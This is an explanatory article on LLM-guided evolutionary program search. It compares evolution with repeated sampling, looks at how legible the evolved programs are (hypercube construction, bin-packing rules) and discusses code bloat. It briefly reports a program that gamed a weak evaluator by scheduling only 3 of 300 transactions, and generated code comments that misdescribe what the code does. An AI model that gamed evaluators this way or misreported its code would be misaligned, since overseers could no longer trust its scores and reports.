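| Scheduling work for a language model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. It was the only task on which evolution led by more than 5% with the same number of tokens. Oved and colleagues explain that making a long series of improvements to a good program helps on this problem, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt does almost as well.

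Evolution's apparent lead over sampling on one task, ordering transactions, shrank after the programs were checked. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as sampling's, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator accepted this. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

The limited budget favors sampling, whose scores had nearly stopped rising on most tasks by the end, while evolution's were still going up. A longer test would probably widen evolution's lead, so Oved and colleagues describe their margins as lower bounds. Even a lead of a few percent can matter, since AlphaEvolve's record for circle packing was an improvement of less than 0.1%.

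#### Two simple baselines on AlphaEvolve's own problems

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. They used ShinkaEvolve because they had no access to AlphaEvolve, and they ran everything with Gemini 2.5 models.

They tested two simple methods, independent sampling and sequential sampling. In sequential sampling, the model generates a batch of programs, then generates another batch after being shown a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of score. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

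ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these results may be due to chance. But one of its developers, Robert Lange, helped with the runs, which makes a poor setup less likely. With 50 programs each, both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from a programming benchmark.

On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling scored 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and sequential sampling 0.0365, which matches AlphaEvolve's published result. These scores are consistent with Oved and colleagues' claim that building on earlier programs helps on this problem. They also suggest that seeing earlier programs may matter more than selecting the best of them, though one problem is weak evidence for that.

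These cheap methods didn't reproduce all of AlphaEvolve's records. On the touching-spheres problem in 11 dimensions, both kinds of sampling reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap doesn't show how much evolution itself contributed.

One search method can easily seem better than another because only its prompt contains expert hints. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing with its usual prompt, which includes expert hints about where to place the circles, and it found its best known result in all three runs. With only a description of the problem, it did so in one run out of three.

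#### Tests that favor evolution

Other studies found more benefit from evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) searched for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. In runs of 64 programs, evolution kept finding better ones, while prompting alone improved little after the first few attempts. Both methods generated the same number of programs, but the study did not match the number of tokens, so evolution may have used more.

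*TurboEvolve* (2026) did match token use, on a problem from mathematical analysis where lower scores are better. Its evolutionary system averaged 0.330, and a control that asked for one program per call averaged 0.353. However, the control used about 21,400 input tokens per program, compared with about 4,500 for TurboEvolve. The control's prompts must have been much longer than a bare task description, so this test differed from the one by Oved and colleagues.

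Better language models may also have reduced the need for evolution. FunSearch used a small model from 2023 that rarely wrote a good program at the first attempt. The models in the 2026 tests were much stronger, and a model gains less from revising its work if its first attempt is already good. This is a guess, but Oved and colleagues found that the size of evolution's lead depends on the model as well as the task.

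Repeated sampling also returns a readable program, so its strong results raise doubts about the value of evolutionary search, but not about expressing answers as code.

### When the restriction to code helps and when it hurts

Restricting a search helps if it removes many poor candidates and keeps the best ones. In the search for admissible sets, requiring symmetry made the space much smaller but left very good sets in it. The same kind of restriction would hurt on a problem whose best solutions are irregular.

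The most important restriction on a search often comes from how people state the problem. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with the uncertainty inequality, where the search looks for a function that gives the lowest possible bound. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both kinds of sampling lowered the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521 when they used the problem as AlphaEvolve's researchers had stated it. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem to allow a wider class of functions and make the search easier. ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. The methods were still searching over code, so the original limit came from the choice of functions.

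The restriction to short code matters less when the program only has to find the answer. An irregular object may have no short description, but a fairly short program can still search for it. The best functions for the overlap problem are highly irregular, and AlphaEvolve found them by evolving search routines.

Code is at a greater disadvantage when the program itself has to combine many inputs. Learning rules in AI research are an example. A learning rule, such as the line of code that moves an option's value towards the latest reward, specifies how a system changes after each experience. Researchers found the Lion optimizer by searching for such rules as code. They have also trained neural networks to serve as the rule, including one for reinforcement learning that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025.

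*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compared several ways of finding learning rules. It rated neural networks best at handling many inputs over long training runs, but almost impossible to interpret. Rules that a language model wrote as code were easy to interpret and needed few trials, but scaled less well. The study also tried to turn a trained network into a formula by symbolic regression. This failed with more than a few inputs, and the search time grew exponentially with the formula's maximum size.

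When a task needs a large neural network, program search can still improve the code around it. In their 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues describe a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid. AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of cases in which the network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. Engineers can read the code that AlphaEvolve changed, but they still can't see how the network arrives at its plans.

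## What people learned from reading the programs

Mathematicians took only a few days to turn one of AlphaEvolve's programs into a theorem. But two computer scientists who studied a bin-packing rule a few lines long had to run experiments to understand it. The table compares the main cases. A reader can follow the steps of a *readable* program, foresee the output of a *predictable* one, and say why an *explained* one works.

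| Program | What readers got from it | Work it took |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible sets (FunSearch) | a symmetry they could reuse, but no full explanation | reading the code, then checking the set |
| Cap set of 512 points (FunSearch) | a simpler construction, still unexplained | simplifying the code by hand |
| Hypercubes (AlphaEvolve) | an explanation with a proof | several days |
| Bin-packing rule c12 (FunSearch) | an explanation | reading the code and some tests |
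| Bin-packing rule c14 (FunSearch) | a rough description of its behavior | several rounds of experiments |

### A symmetry in the code for admissible sets

Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that FunSearch's program for admissible sets of vectors with 12 entries handled the positions in four groups of three: 0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; 2, 6 and 10; and 3, 7 and 11. They then checked the set and found that rotating the entries of a vector within any group gives a vector that is also in the set. For example, if the set contains a vector with 1, 2 and 0 at positions 0, 4 and 8, it also contains the vectors with 0, 1, 2 and with 2, 0, 1 at those positions and the same entries elsewhere.

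Someone with only the list of 792 vectors could also have found this symmetry, because a computer could test all 15,400 ways to divide 12 positions into four groups of three. But they would first have needed a reason to look for such groups, and reading the code provided that reason.

Searching only for symmetric sets leaves far fewer choices. Three positions that each hold 0, 1 or 2 can be filled in 27 ways, but only 11 if rotations count as the same. For 24 positions in eight groups of three, this reduces about 282 billion vectors to 214 million families. The smaller search let the researchers find the large set that gives their best bound.

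People can reuse the symmetry, but it doesn't explain why sets that have it can be so large.

The cap set of 512 points is harder to explain, although people have simplified its program too. The priority the program gives a vector depends partly on whether entries at the same distance from its start and end are equal. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this to construct the set explicitly by hand. They also found that it shares some properties with the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions. Two years later, in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) reported that they still had no satisfying explanation of why the set is so large, and that there may not be one. Jordan Ellenberg worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the code isn't the reason.

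### A formula that mathematicians already knew

In another of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote out an exact formula for the best function in a functional inequality. A functional inequality limits one overall measure of a function in terms of another. The answer was a Talenti function, a type that mathematicians have known since the 1970s. In three dimensions, the simplest example is

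```
f = 1 / √(1 + r²)
```

where r is the distance from the center. It is the best function for Sobolev's inequality, which limits how large a function can be overall for a given amount of steepness. On the usual ratio of size to steepness, this function scores 0.183, the highest possible, while a bell curve scores 0.123.

A specialist can recognize such a formula at once and compare it with the published theorem. A search that returned the function's values at thousands of points might score almost as well, but the reader would have to guess the formula from the numbers.

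In the Talenti case, AlphaEvolve's language models may have reproduced the answer from their training data. Georgiev and colleagues contrast well-known inequalities, such as the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality, with a less familiar one that the models didn't seem to connect with published results. AlphaEvolve didn't reach the best known constant for the less familiar inequality. The Talenti case is therefore good evidence that program search can return an answer in a form experts recognize, but experts learned nothing new about the inequality from it.

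### The hypercube program

The program that Ellenberg and colleagues studied led to new mathematics. Their problem concerns arrangements of n cards numbered 0 to n − 1. The disorder of an arrangement is the number of pairs of cards in the wrong order. In the Bruhat order, one arrangement is below another if a series of swaps, each increasing the disorder, turns the first into the second. An interval consists of two given arrangements and all the arrangements between them.

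Some intervals have the structure of a hypercube, which generalizes the square and cube to any number of dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a series of yes-or-no answers, one per dimension. Libedinsky (2026), in *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI*, compares finding a large hypercube in the Bruhat order to finding a perfectly aligned block inside a scrambled Rubik's cube.

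The researchers searched for two arrangements with a large *d-invariant*. A computer can calculate this number quickly, and it equals the dimension when the interval is a hypercube. They had already found pairs by hand with a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n, and they wanted to know whether larger values were possible.

#### What they learned from FunSearch

They tried FunSearch first, with a cheap language model, and spent about $10 in total. For n = 11, it found a program that scored 17 (2n − 5). The program returned three arrangements instead of two, and the evaluator ignored the third. The same program scored only 13 for n = 13, but a second search that started from it soon reached 21.

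The important difference between the programs was where one range of numbers started. The first program started it at n / 3 and the second at n / 4, both rounded down. With n = 11 in the first and n = 13 in the second, both ranges start at 3. The researchers tried other starting points by hand and found that 3 seemed to work best for every n. With the start fixed at 3, the program appeared to give 2n − 5 for every n, but they didn't write a proof because a better construction soon replaced this one.

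A reader could make this correction because the code showed that one program had calculated the 3 from n / 3. The two arrangements alone would not have shown this.

#### From a long program to a short construction

The researchers then switched to AlphaEvolve and scored each program by its average result for every n from 10 to 50. After several hours, the best programs were only slightly better than the handmade construction. By the next morning, AlphaEvolve had found a program whose results grew faster than any fixed multiple of n. The run tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs, and its language model calls would have cost about $70 at public prices.

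In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) writes that the team had a program that performed well "but we didn't understand why". He describes the next several days as "decompiling" it into something with human meaning. The program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. It included a simulated annealing routine that the researchers believe almost never ran, and a search through many constructions that always chose the same one.

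The small part that did the work has a simple description when n is a power of 2. To find which card goes in a position, write the position in binary and reverse the digits. For n = 8:

```
position     0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7
in binary   000  001  010  011  100  101  110  111
reversed    000  100  010  110  001  101  011  111
card         0    4    2    6    1    5    3    7
```

The second arrangement is the same row of cards backwards: 7, 3, 5, 1, 6, 2, 4, 0.

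With four cards, it is easy to see why the arrangements between these two form a hypercube. The two arrangements are 0, 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, 0. Any arrangement between them is fixed by the answers to four questions:

- Is the first card lower than the second?
- Is the third card lower than the fourth?
- Does card 0 come before card 1?
- Does card 2 come before card 3?

Answering yes to all four questions gives the arrangement 0, 2, 1, 3, and answering no to all four gives 3, 1, 2, 0. Answering no to only the third question gives 1, 2, 0, 3. Each of the 16 combinations of answers gives a different arrangement, so the interval is a four-dimensional hypercube. Eight cards need 12 such questions.

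Ellenberg and colleagues proved that the same idea works for every power of 2. If n = 2^m, the dimension is m × 2^(m−1), which equals (n/2) log₂ n.

| Cards | Earlier construction, 2n − 4 | New construction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

No hypercube can have more than twice the new dimension, because it would have more corners than there are arrangements of the cards.

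#### Why this program was easier to explain

The team was well prepared to understand the program. Geordie Williamson had worked on the Bruhat order for years, and the researchers already suspected that large d-invariants were related to hypercubes. They had found the pair for eight cards themselves, but without noticing the reversed binary digits. They noticed the pattern because the program applied the same construction to larger numbers of cards.

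AlphaEvolve had written clearer programs earlier in the run. Some programs in the logs explicitly reversed binary digits, but they scored badly when n wasn't a power of 2, and the final program didn't descend from them. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest a scoring rule that would have given those programs more credit by letting a good result for a smaller n count for larger ones too. The choice of scoring rule can therefore affect how much work readers must do to understand the final program.

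*Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) gives a new proof that the intervals are hypercubes and uses them to study the shapes of related geometric objects. People therefore know why the program's construction works and have reused the idea.

Ellenberg and colleagues say that most small improvements found by such systems are difficult to interpret. They think it is probably no coincidence that this program gave a much better kind of result, was easy to interpret and worked for sizes outside the test range. All three would follow if the program had found a simple general pattern, while a small gain on one size may come from details that matter only for that size.

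### When another AI system does the explaining

People don't always do the explaining themselves. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional space with p³ points. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one of its constructions has size

```
p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8
```

For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Google's reasoning system Deep Think worked out the formula from AlphaEvolve's program and proved it. A third system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into a form a computer could check.

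In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof connected the construction with elliptic curves, which explained why part of the size formula grows like p^1.5 rather than as a simple polynomial. AlphaProof couldn't handle this proof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand and learned something that wasn't obvious from the program alone.

A verified proof guarantees that a construction works, but it may not give anyone an idea they can use elsewhere. Williamson warns that increasingly powerful AI systems will provide proofs without understanding, and he thinks mathematicians will have to change what they reward.

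AlphaEvolve's program for a related problem, Nikodym sets, produced a construction that was hard to follow, but Georgiev and colleagues call the program "a great jumping-off point for human intuition". In three dimensions, it used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analyzing. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces and added some random choices, which gave a better construction than either AlphaEvolve's or the best published one.

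### Two bin-packing rules in detail

Herrmann and Pallez also replaced complicated evolved programs with something simpler and better, but they drew a much less favorable conclusion. They studied two of FunSearch's bin-packing rules, c12 and c14, and one from a later system, EoH.

FunSearch evolved c12 for bins of capacity 150 and items of any whole-number size from 20 to 100, all equally likely. The rule scores each bin by the gap that the new item would leave:

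| Gap left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and can go in either a bin with 55 units left or an empty one. Using the first bin would leave a gap of 15, which scores 0.97. Using the empty bin would leave a gap of 110, which scores 0.99, so c12 opens the empty bin, whereas BestFit would use the first one.

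Putting the item in the bin with 55 units left would leave a gap of 15, which would stay empty because no item is smaller than 20. If the item goes in a new bin instead, a later item of size 48 to 55 can fill the 55 units almost completely. About one item in ten is in that range, so one will probably arrive soon if the list is long, but may never arrive if it is short. Herrmann and Pallez found that BestFit does better on average with fewer than 90 items, while c12 uses about 2% fewer bins on lists of 500.

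The table also contains scores that make no difference. An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so c12 never chooses a bin that would have a gap of 8 to 21. Herrmann and Pallez point out that ten lines of the code could be removed without changing any decision. The remaining code is close to a two-part rule: use the tightest bin if the gap would be 7 or less, and otherwise use the first bin where the gap would be more than 21.

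Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described this general strategy, which avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. Herrmann and Pallez added the exact limits and explained when the strategy works, so rule c12 is both readable and predictable.

#### Why c14 is harder

FunSearch evolved c14 for bins of capacity 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution. About four items in five are between 20 and 60. The rule is shorter than c12 and amounts to this:

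```
score = (room − 100)² / item + room² / item² + room² / item³
if room > item:  score = −score
subtract the previous bin's score from each bin's score
```

Here `room` is the space left in a bin before the item goes in. Without the last line, the rule would be fairly clear. It would put the item in a bin that it fills exactly, or open a new one. The last line makes each bin's score depend on the bin that happens to come before it in the list.

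The effect shows up with an item of size 40, two partly full bins with 50 and 70 units left, and some empty bins after them:

| Order of the bins | Score with 50 left | Score with 70 left | Score of first empty bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70, empty | −64.1 | 38.5 | 19.2 | bin with 70 left |
| 70, 50, empty | −38.5 | −25.6 | 57.7 | empty bin |

Both rows contain the same bins, but the choices differ. A reader with a calculator can work out any one of these decisions, but it is hard to tell from the code what the rule will do over thousands of items.

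Herrmann and Pallez therefore compared c14, one item at a time, with WorstFit, which puts each item in the bin with the most room. On a list of 50,000 items, the two rules usually agreed when neither opened a new bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have left a gap of less than about 20. The researchers concluded that c14 roughly does the following:

- If the item fills a bin exactly, use that bin.
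- Otherwise, if a bin would have more than about 20 units left, use WorstFit.
- Otherwise, open a new bin.

The code does not contain the number 20. Even this description is approximate, and Herrmann and Pallez say they left out the unsuccessful experiments.

Their comparison of this work to studying a black box is slightly overstated. They tested c14 against WorstFit because the formula suggested that the rule often favors nearly empty bins. With a black box, they would have needed another way to arrive at that test. Still, reading the formula gave them only a hypothesis, and most of what they learned came from the experiments.

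#### The EoH rule

EoH, a system that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, evolves a description in plain language along with each program. Its rule for the Weibull lists depends only on the item and the bin, so Herrmann and Pallez find it less opaque than c14, though still hard to explain. Leaving out a bonus for very small items and a term that matters only for very tight fits, each bin's score is

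```
item × √gap / (item + gap)
```

Some algebra shows that the score is highest when the gap is as large as the item, so for an item of size 40 the best bin has 80 units left. If no such bin exists, the item goes to whichever bin scores highest, including an empty bin, which scores 3.098. A gap of 26 scores 3.090 and a gap of 27 scores 3.102. The rule therefore opens a new bin when every bin in use would be left with a gap of 2 to 26. Like c12 and c14, it avoids small gaps.

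The comments in the EoH code can mislead a reader. One describes an adjustment that will "penalize large bins", but the adjustment raises those bins' scores. Descriptive comments make a program seem easier to understand, but the evaluator doesn't check whether they are true.

#### Two numbers instead of a program

Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simpler rule based on what the evolved ones had in common. It has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

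```
if a bin would have a gap of at most a:    use the tightest fit
else if a bin would have more than b left: choose one of those bins
else:                                      open a new bin
```

In the second step, ab-FirstFit takes the first suitable bin, and ab-WorstFit takes the one with the most room. The table gives the best settings that Herrmann and Pallez found for FunSearch's two kinds of list.

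| Items | Rule | a | b | Saving over BestFit | Saving over the evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100, equally likely | ab-FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% over c12 |
| Weibull | ab-WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% over c14 |

These rules use about 973 and 966 bins for every 1,000 that BestFit uses. The lead over c14 is only about one bin in a thousand, so the main advantage over it is clarity. Users can reason about a and b because a is the largest gap worth accepting and b should be large enough for another item to fit. Several other settings worked about as well, and all the experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop.

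Like the evolved rules, the new rules rely on later items to fill the bins they leave open, so they can do badly on short lists. In the worst case, a rule uses capacity / (capacity − b) times as many bins as necessary. With a capacity of 150 and b = 24, that is 19% too many.

### What happens with other item sizes

FunSearch's rules worked well on longer lists of the same kind, but other item sizes are a harder test. According to Herrmann and Pallez, *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) found that many evolved bin-packing rules overfit and work well only on narrow groups of problems. Herrmann and Pallez got similar results when they changed the parameters of the two distributions. On one Weibull distribution with larger items, c14 did so badly that they couldn't fit its result on the graph with the others.

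The new rules beat every evolved rule in these tests, but the comparison favors the new rules. Herrmann and Pallez chose a and b separately for each distribution but left the evolved rules unchanged. They acknowledge that their rule is also specific to one distribution once a and b are fixed. A fairer test would rerun the evolutionary search for each distribution, although that would take far more computing.

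The explanation carries over from one distribution to another. Someone who knows that c12 avoids gaps too small for any item can adjust its limits when the smallest item changes from 20 to 30. It is much harder to see how to adjust c14, because no number in its code corresponds to those limits.

### Did the evolved rules help people find better ones?

A defender of FunSearch could argue that Herrmann and Pallez found their rule only because FunSearch had shown that BestFit could be beaten. They partly accept this, saying that knowing a better solution exists is a major advantage. They also say their study seems to support the process FunSearch's researchers intended, in which people examine a program and develop its ideas further. But they call their work "informed exploration" and don't think it shows any insight by the language model.

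They argue in part that nobody had studied these particular lists before, probably because the problem didn't seem important. If so, a person looking at the problem for the first time might have found a similar rule without help. But mathematicians had worked on bounds for cap sets for decades, so it is less likely that someone would soon have found the symmetry in admissible sets anyway.

Herrmann and Pallez also say that the patterns they identified weren't explicit in the evolved programs. That is true of c14's limit of about 20, but c12's code contains both of its limits, 7 and 21, and their new rule has the same form. So they got an idea from c12, as well as proof that BestFit could be beaten, and used c14 mainly as a score to match.

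Georgiev and colleagues count the Nikodym program as a success, although they too replaced it with something simpler. The difference is mostly in the standards applied. A program that people don't fully understand can be a useful starting point without being interpretable.

### When the search is readable but the result is not

In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the program and the object it finds can differ greatly in legibility. Here is a made-up search routine for improving a function with 50,000 steps:

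```
heights = the best list of 50,000 heights found so far
repeat until time runs out:
    trial = heights, each moved slightly in the direction that raises the score
    keep trial if it scores higher
```

A programmer can follow every line of the routine and explain why the score rises. But the result is a list of 50,000 heights, and reading the routine doesn't explain why those heights are good.

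Georgiev and colleagues found a function of this size while studying how closely a function's overlap with itself can resemble a flat block. Other researchers had recently raised the best known score from 0.889 to 0.9016, out of a possible 1. AlphaEvolve reached 0.961 with a method similar to the routine above, plus some extra rules of thumb. Georgiev and colleagues describe the function as highly irregular and difficult even to plot. Anyone can verify that it scores 0.961, but it doesn't suggest a general construction.

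The evolved search routines are often harder to follow than this one, but the objects they find are sometimes simple enough that people can learn from them. An object that AlphaEvolve found in search mode for the arithmetic Kakeya problem inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors.

Mathematicians can learn from a program's output even without studying its code. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to confirm their description of the values for which an inequality about polynomials holds. It returned polynomials that suggested the inequality also holds for some values they had ruled out. When they looked at these polynomials, they saw they had overlooked the condition that the roots must add up to zero. Part of their argument needed real roots that were all the same distance from zero, and an odd number of such roots can't add up to zero unless they are all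 zero. They corrected their description and proposed two new inequalities, which they have not yet proved.

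## Do equations and programs stay legible as they grow?

FunSearch's bin-packing rule c12 is longer than c14 but much easier to understand, so a longer program isn't always less legible. Still, a search needs a number to minimize, and that number is usually a measure of size.

### Measures of size

Researchers usually measure an equation's complexity by counting the nodes in its expression tree. For programs, they often count lines, although the result depends on the code's layout. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) counts the names, numbers and symbols in a program, as well as the independent paths through it, a measure called cyclomatic complexity. The Collatz loop scores only 3 on this measure because it contains one loop and one choice, yet nobody can predict how long it will run.

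Halstead effort is meant to estimate how much work it takes to understand and write a program. It separates operators, such as + and =, from operands, which are the variables and constants they act on. Wang and colleagues, who used it for their rock-paper-scissors programs, give these formulas:

```
volume     = (N1 + N2) × log2(n1 + n2)
difficulty = (n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2)
effort     = volume × difficulty
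```

N1 is the total number of operators and n1 the number of different ones. N2 and n2 are the same counts for operands.

The line `y = a*x + b` has three operators (=, * and +) and four operands (y, a, x and b), each appearing once. Its volume is 7 × log2(7) = 19.7, its difficulty is 3/2 × 4/4 = 1.5, and its effort is 29.5.

Effort grows faster than length. If the next line is `y = a*y + b`, the code doubles in length but contains no new names or symbols. Volume and difficulty both double, so effort quadruples to 118. If the second line used four new names instead, effort would rise only to 73.

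This helps to explain the figures for DataDIVER, the system that evolved programs to predict the choices of people and animals. Its most accurate programs had 2.7 times as many lines as the hand-built models but 12.7 times the Halstead effort. If effort grows with the square of length, the extra lines would account for only about 7.3 times the effort, so the individual lines were probably denser too.

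### What the measures miss

Kepler's law, written as `T = 365.25 * a**1.5`, also has a Halstead effort of 29.5. So does the fitted formula `T = 362.4 * a**1.5054`, although an astronomer would recognize the constants in the law and not those in the fit. Replacing the power operator with an obscure function of two inputs or renaming T and a to q7 and q8 wouldn't change the score either.

A smaller formula can also be clear in one respect and obscure in another. In *SRBench++* (2025), an extension of Cava Lab's benchmark, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues tested whether equation searches could recover this formula:

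```
0.4 × x1 × x2 − 1.5 × x1 + 2.5 × x2 + 1
```

A search called Bingo returned the following:

```
0.4 × (x1 + 6.25) × (x2 − 3.75) + 10.37
```

Bingo's version equals the original apart from rounding, and has 11 nodes instead of 15. Which one is more legible depends on what the reader wants to know. The original makes it easy to see that the result is 1 when both variables are zero, while Bingo's makes it easy to see that x1 has no effect when x2 is 3.75.

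De Franca and colleagues also point out that nested functions are hard to follow but take few nodes. For example, sin(e^√x) has four nodes, while √x + e^x × sin(x) has eight. A reader can picture the longer formula one term at a time, as a slowly rising curve plus a wave that grows taller. The shorter one is a wave that speeds up as x grows, completing more than five cycles between x = 9 and x = 16, which is hard to guess from the formula.

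Interactions between lines are another problem. Consider these two:

```
a = a + b
b = b + a
```

If a starts at 1 and b at 2, they end at 3 and 5. With the lines in the opposite order, they end at 4 and 3. Halstead effort is the same in both cases because it ignores order, but a reader has to keep track of the order. In a long program, a line may depend on a value changed a hundred lines earlier.

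Size measures also count code that never affects the result, such as the ten removable lines in c12. This code does make more work for readers until they discover they can ignore it, but size alone doesn't show whether a program is long because its idea is complicated or because a simple idea is surrounded by code that doesn't affect the result, as in AlphaEvolve's hypercube program.

### Why evolved formulas bloat

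Researchers have known about bloat since the early days of genetic programming, and Aldeia still lists unnecessarily complex models among the field's long-standing problems. Bloat has several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same search.

One reason formulas grow during a search is that useless code protects useful code from mutation. Suppose a search has found Kepler's law, which has five nodes, and adds 0 times some nine-node expression to it. The formula now has 17 nodes, and those nine can't affect the result. A mutation that changes one node at random has a 53% chance of hitting one of the nine and leaving the score unchanged. In the five-node version, nearly every mutation lowers the score. The padded formula therefore has more offspring that score as well as it does, and the padding spreads with them.

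Useless code is also easier to add than to remove. The search can insert a branch of any size under the zero without changing the score, but it can remove at most the nine nodes already there before it starts removing parts of the law itself. On average, then, changes that don't affect the score add more code than they remove.

Another explanation is that large trees vastly outnumber small ones. Kepler's law can be written in many more ways with fifteen nodes than with five, for example by adding a term and subtracting it again. If a search moves randomly among formulas with equal scores, it will therefore land mostly on long ones.

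Crossover, which swaps branches between two formulas, can also cause growth. Suppose two formulas have nine nodes each, and crossover swaps a seven-node branch from one for a single variable from the other. The offspring have 3 and 15 nodes, so the average is still 9. But very small formulas usually fit badly, and if selection discards the one with 3 nodes, the average size rises.

#### Extra terms that improve the fit

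Some growth improves the score, so it isn't strictly bloat, but it still makes the results harder to read, as bloat does. On one SRBench++ task with noisy data, PS-Tree produced the most accurate and the most complex formulas. De Franca and colleagues think it probably added expressions to account for the noise.

Slightly wrong constants can also keep a formula long. One SRBench++ problem divided the formula shown earlier by 0.2 × (x1² + x2²) + 1, which gives 27 nodes in all. The closest answer came from Operon and had 59 nodes. In place of the simple denominator, it had this:

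```
(0.2 × x1² + 1)
    × √(0.19 × x2² / (0.2 × x1² + 1) + 1)
    × √(0.21 × x2² / (0.2 × x1² + 1) + 1)
```

If 0.19 and 0.21 were both 0.2, the two square roots would be equal, and their product would simplify to the right denominator. Algebra software can't make this simplification while the constants differ, but a person could, though only after suspecting that they should be equal.

### Do language models bloat code too?

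FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models, which don't choose branches at random, so the explanations based on random changes apply less directly to them. A model trained on a lot of code can recognize that anything multiplied by zero is useless, and it can rewrite a clumsy passage in one step, where random mutation would need a long series of lucky changes.

But the code also grows for other reasons. The prompt gives the model a working program to improve. Adding a special case is often safer than removing lines whose purpose is unclear, and unnecessary code doesn't lower a program's score unless the evaluator penalizes size.

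The edit format may contribute to the programs' growth. In the rock-paper-scissors study, Wang and colleagues told the model to quote the exact lines it wanted to replace, up to four at a time. The model could add ten lines with one edit but needed three edits to delete ten. However, the study's second objective, low Halstead effort, favored simpler programs.

### How much evolved programs grow

Pelleriti and colleagues measured program growth in 121 runs of four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The table compares the best program at the end of each run with the starting program.

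| Problems | Runs | Lines of code (median) | Numerical constants (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, in Python | 59 | 1.33 times as many | 1.70 times as many |
| Programming contests, in C++ | 62 | about the same | about the same |

At the median rates, a mathematical program that began with 60 lines and 20 constants would end with about 80 lines and 34 constants, which a programmer could still read. The contest runs started from large programs and refined them without making them longer.

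The rise in constants is the more worrying change for readers, because a number such as 0.37 rarely comes with an explanation. Adjusting numbers was also the most common type of edit.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from such adjustments. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimizer, using 24 evaluations each. The tuned program did at least as well as the best program of the whole run in 13 of 15 comparisons. A reader who wants to understand the result could therefore often study an earlier program, which will probably be shorter.

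These runs lasted only 100 rounds, while AlphaEvolve may try thousands of programs, so the growth could be larger there. The DataDIVER figures come from AlphaEvolve but don't measure growth during a run, because they compare the evolved programs with models that experts wrote separately.

#### When longer code scores better

Van Stein and colleagues studied LLaMEA and EoH, two systems in which a language model repeatedly revises algorithms. The code from LLaMEA tended to get longer during a run, especially with GPT-4o. The researchers graph this trend but don't give an overall growth rate. Newer models may behave differently from the ones they used (GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o).

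In the same study, more complex code tended to score better for bin packing and for general-purpose optimization, where an algorithm has to find the lowest point of an unknown function. The added complexity may not have caused the better scores, because both can rise during a run for separate reasons.

For the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, simpler code tended to do better. One version of LLaMEA found a nearly optimal solution within its first 20 programs and never improved on it, so any code it added after that was bloat.

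### An expert judges formulas for COVID-19

SRBench++ is unusual because it uses an expert's assessment of the formulas as well as their size. It began as a 2022 competition between 12 equation searches from different research teams, who didn't know the tasks in advance. Two searches dropped out because they did no better than plain linear regression, and one arrived too late for the main tests.

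The expert's part of the test used New York State data from August 2020 to April 2022. The searches had to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths two weeks ahead, using figures from the previous two weeks. They could also use data on vaccinations, mask mandates and school closures. Each search ran ten times per data set, and the formula with the best R² on the test data went to the expert.

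The expert was Maimuna Majumder, an infectious disease specialist and co-author of the paper. For each formula, she rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The final score combined her rating with the formula's accuracy and simplicity.

| Place | Search | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uDSR | 5.75 |
| 2 | QLattice | 5.21 |
| 3 | GeneticEngine | 4.99 |
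| 4 | Operon | 4.80 |
| 5 | Bingo | 4.66 |
| 6 | PySR | 4.17 |
| 7 | PS-Tree | 3.15 |
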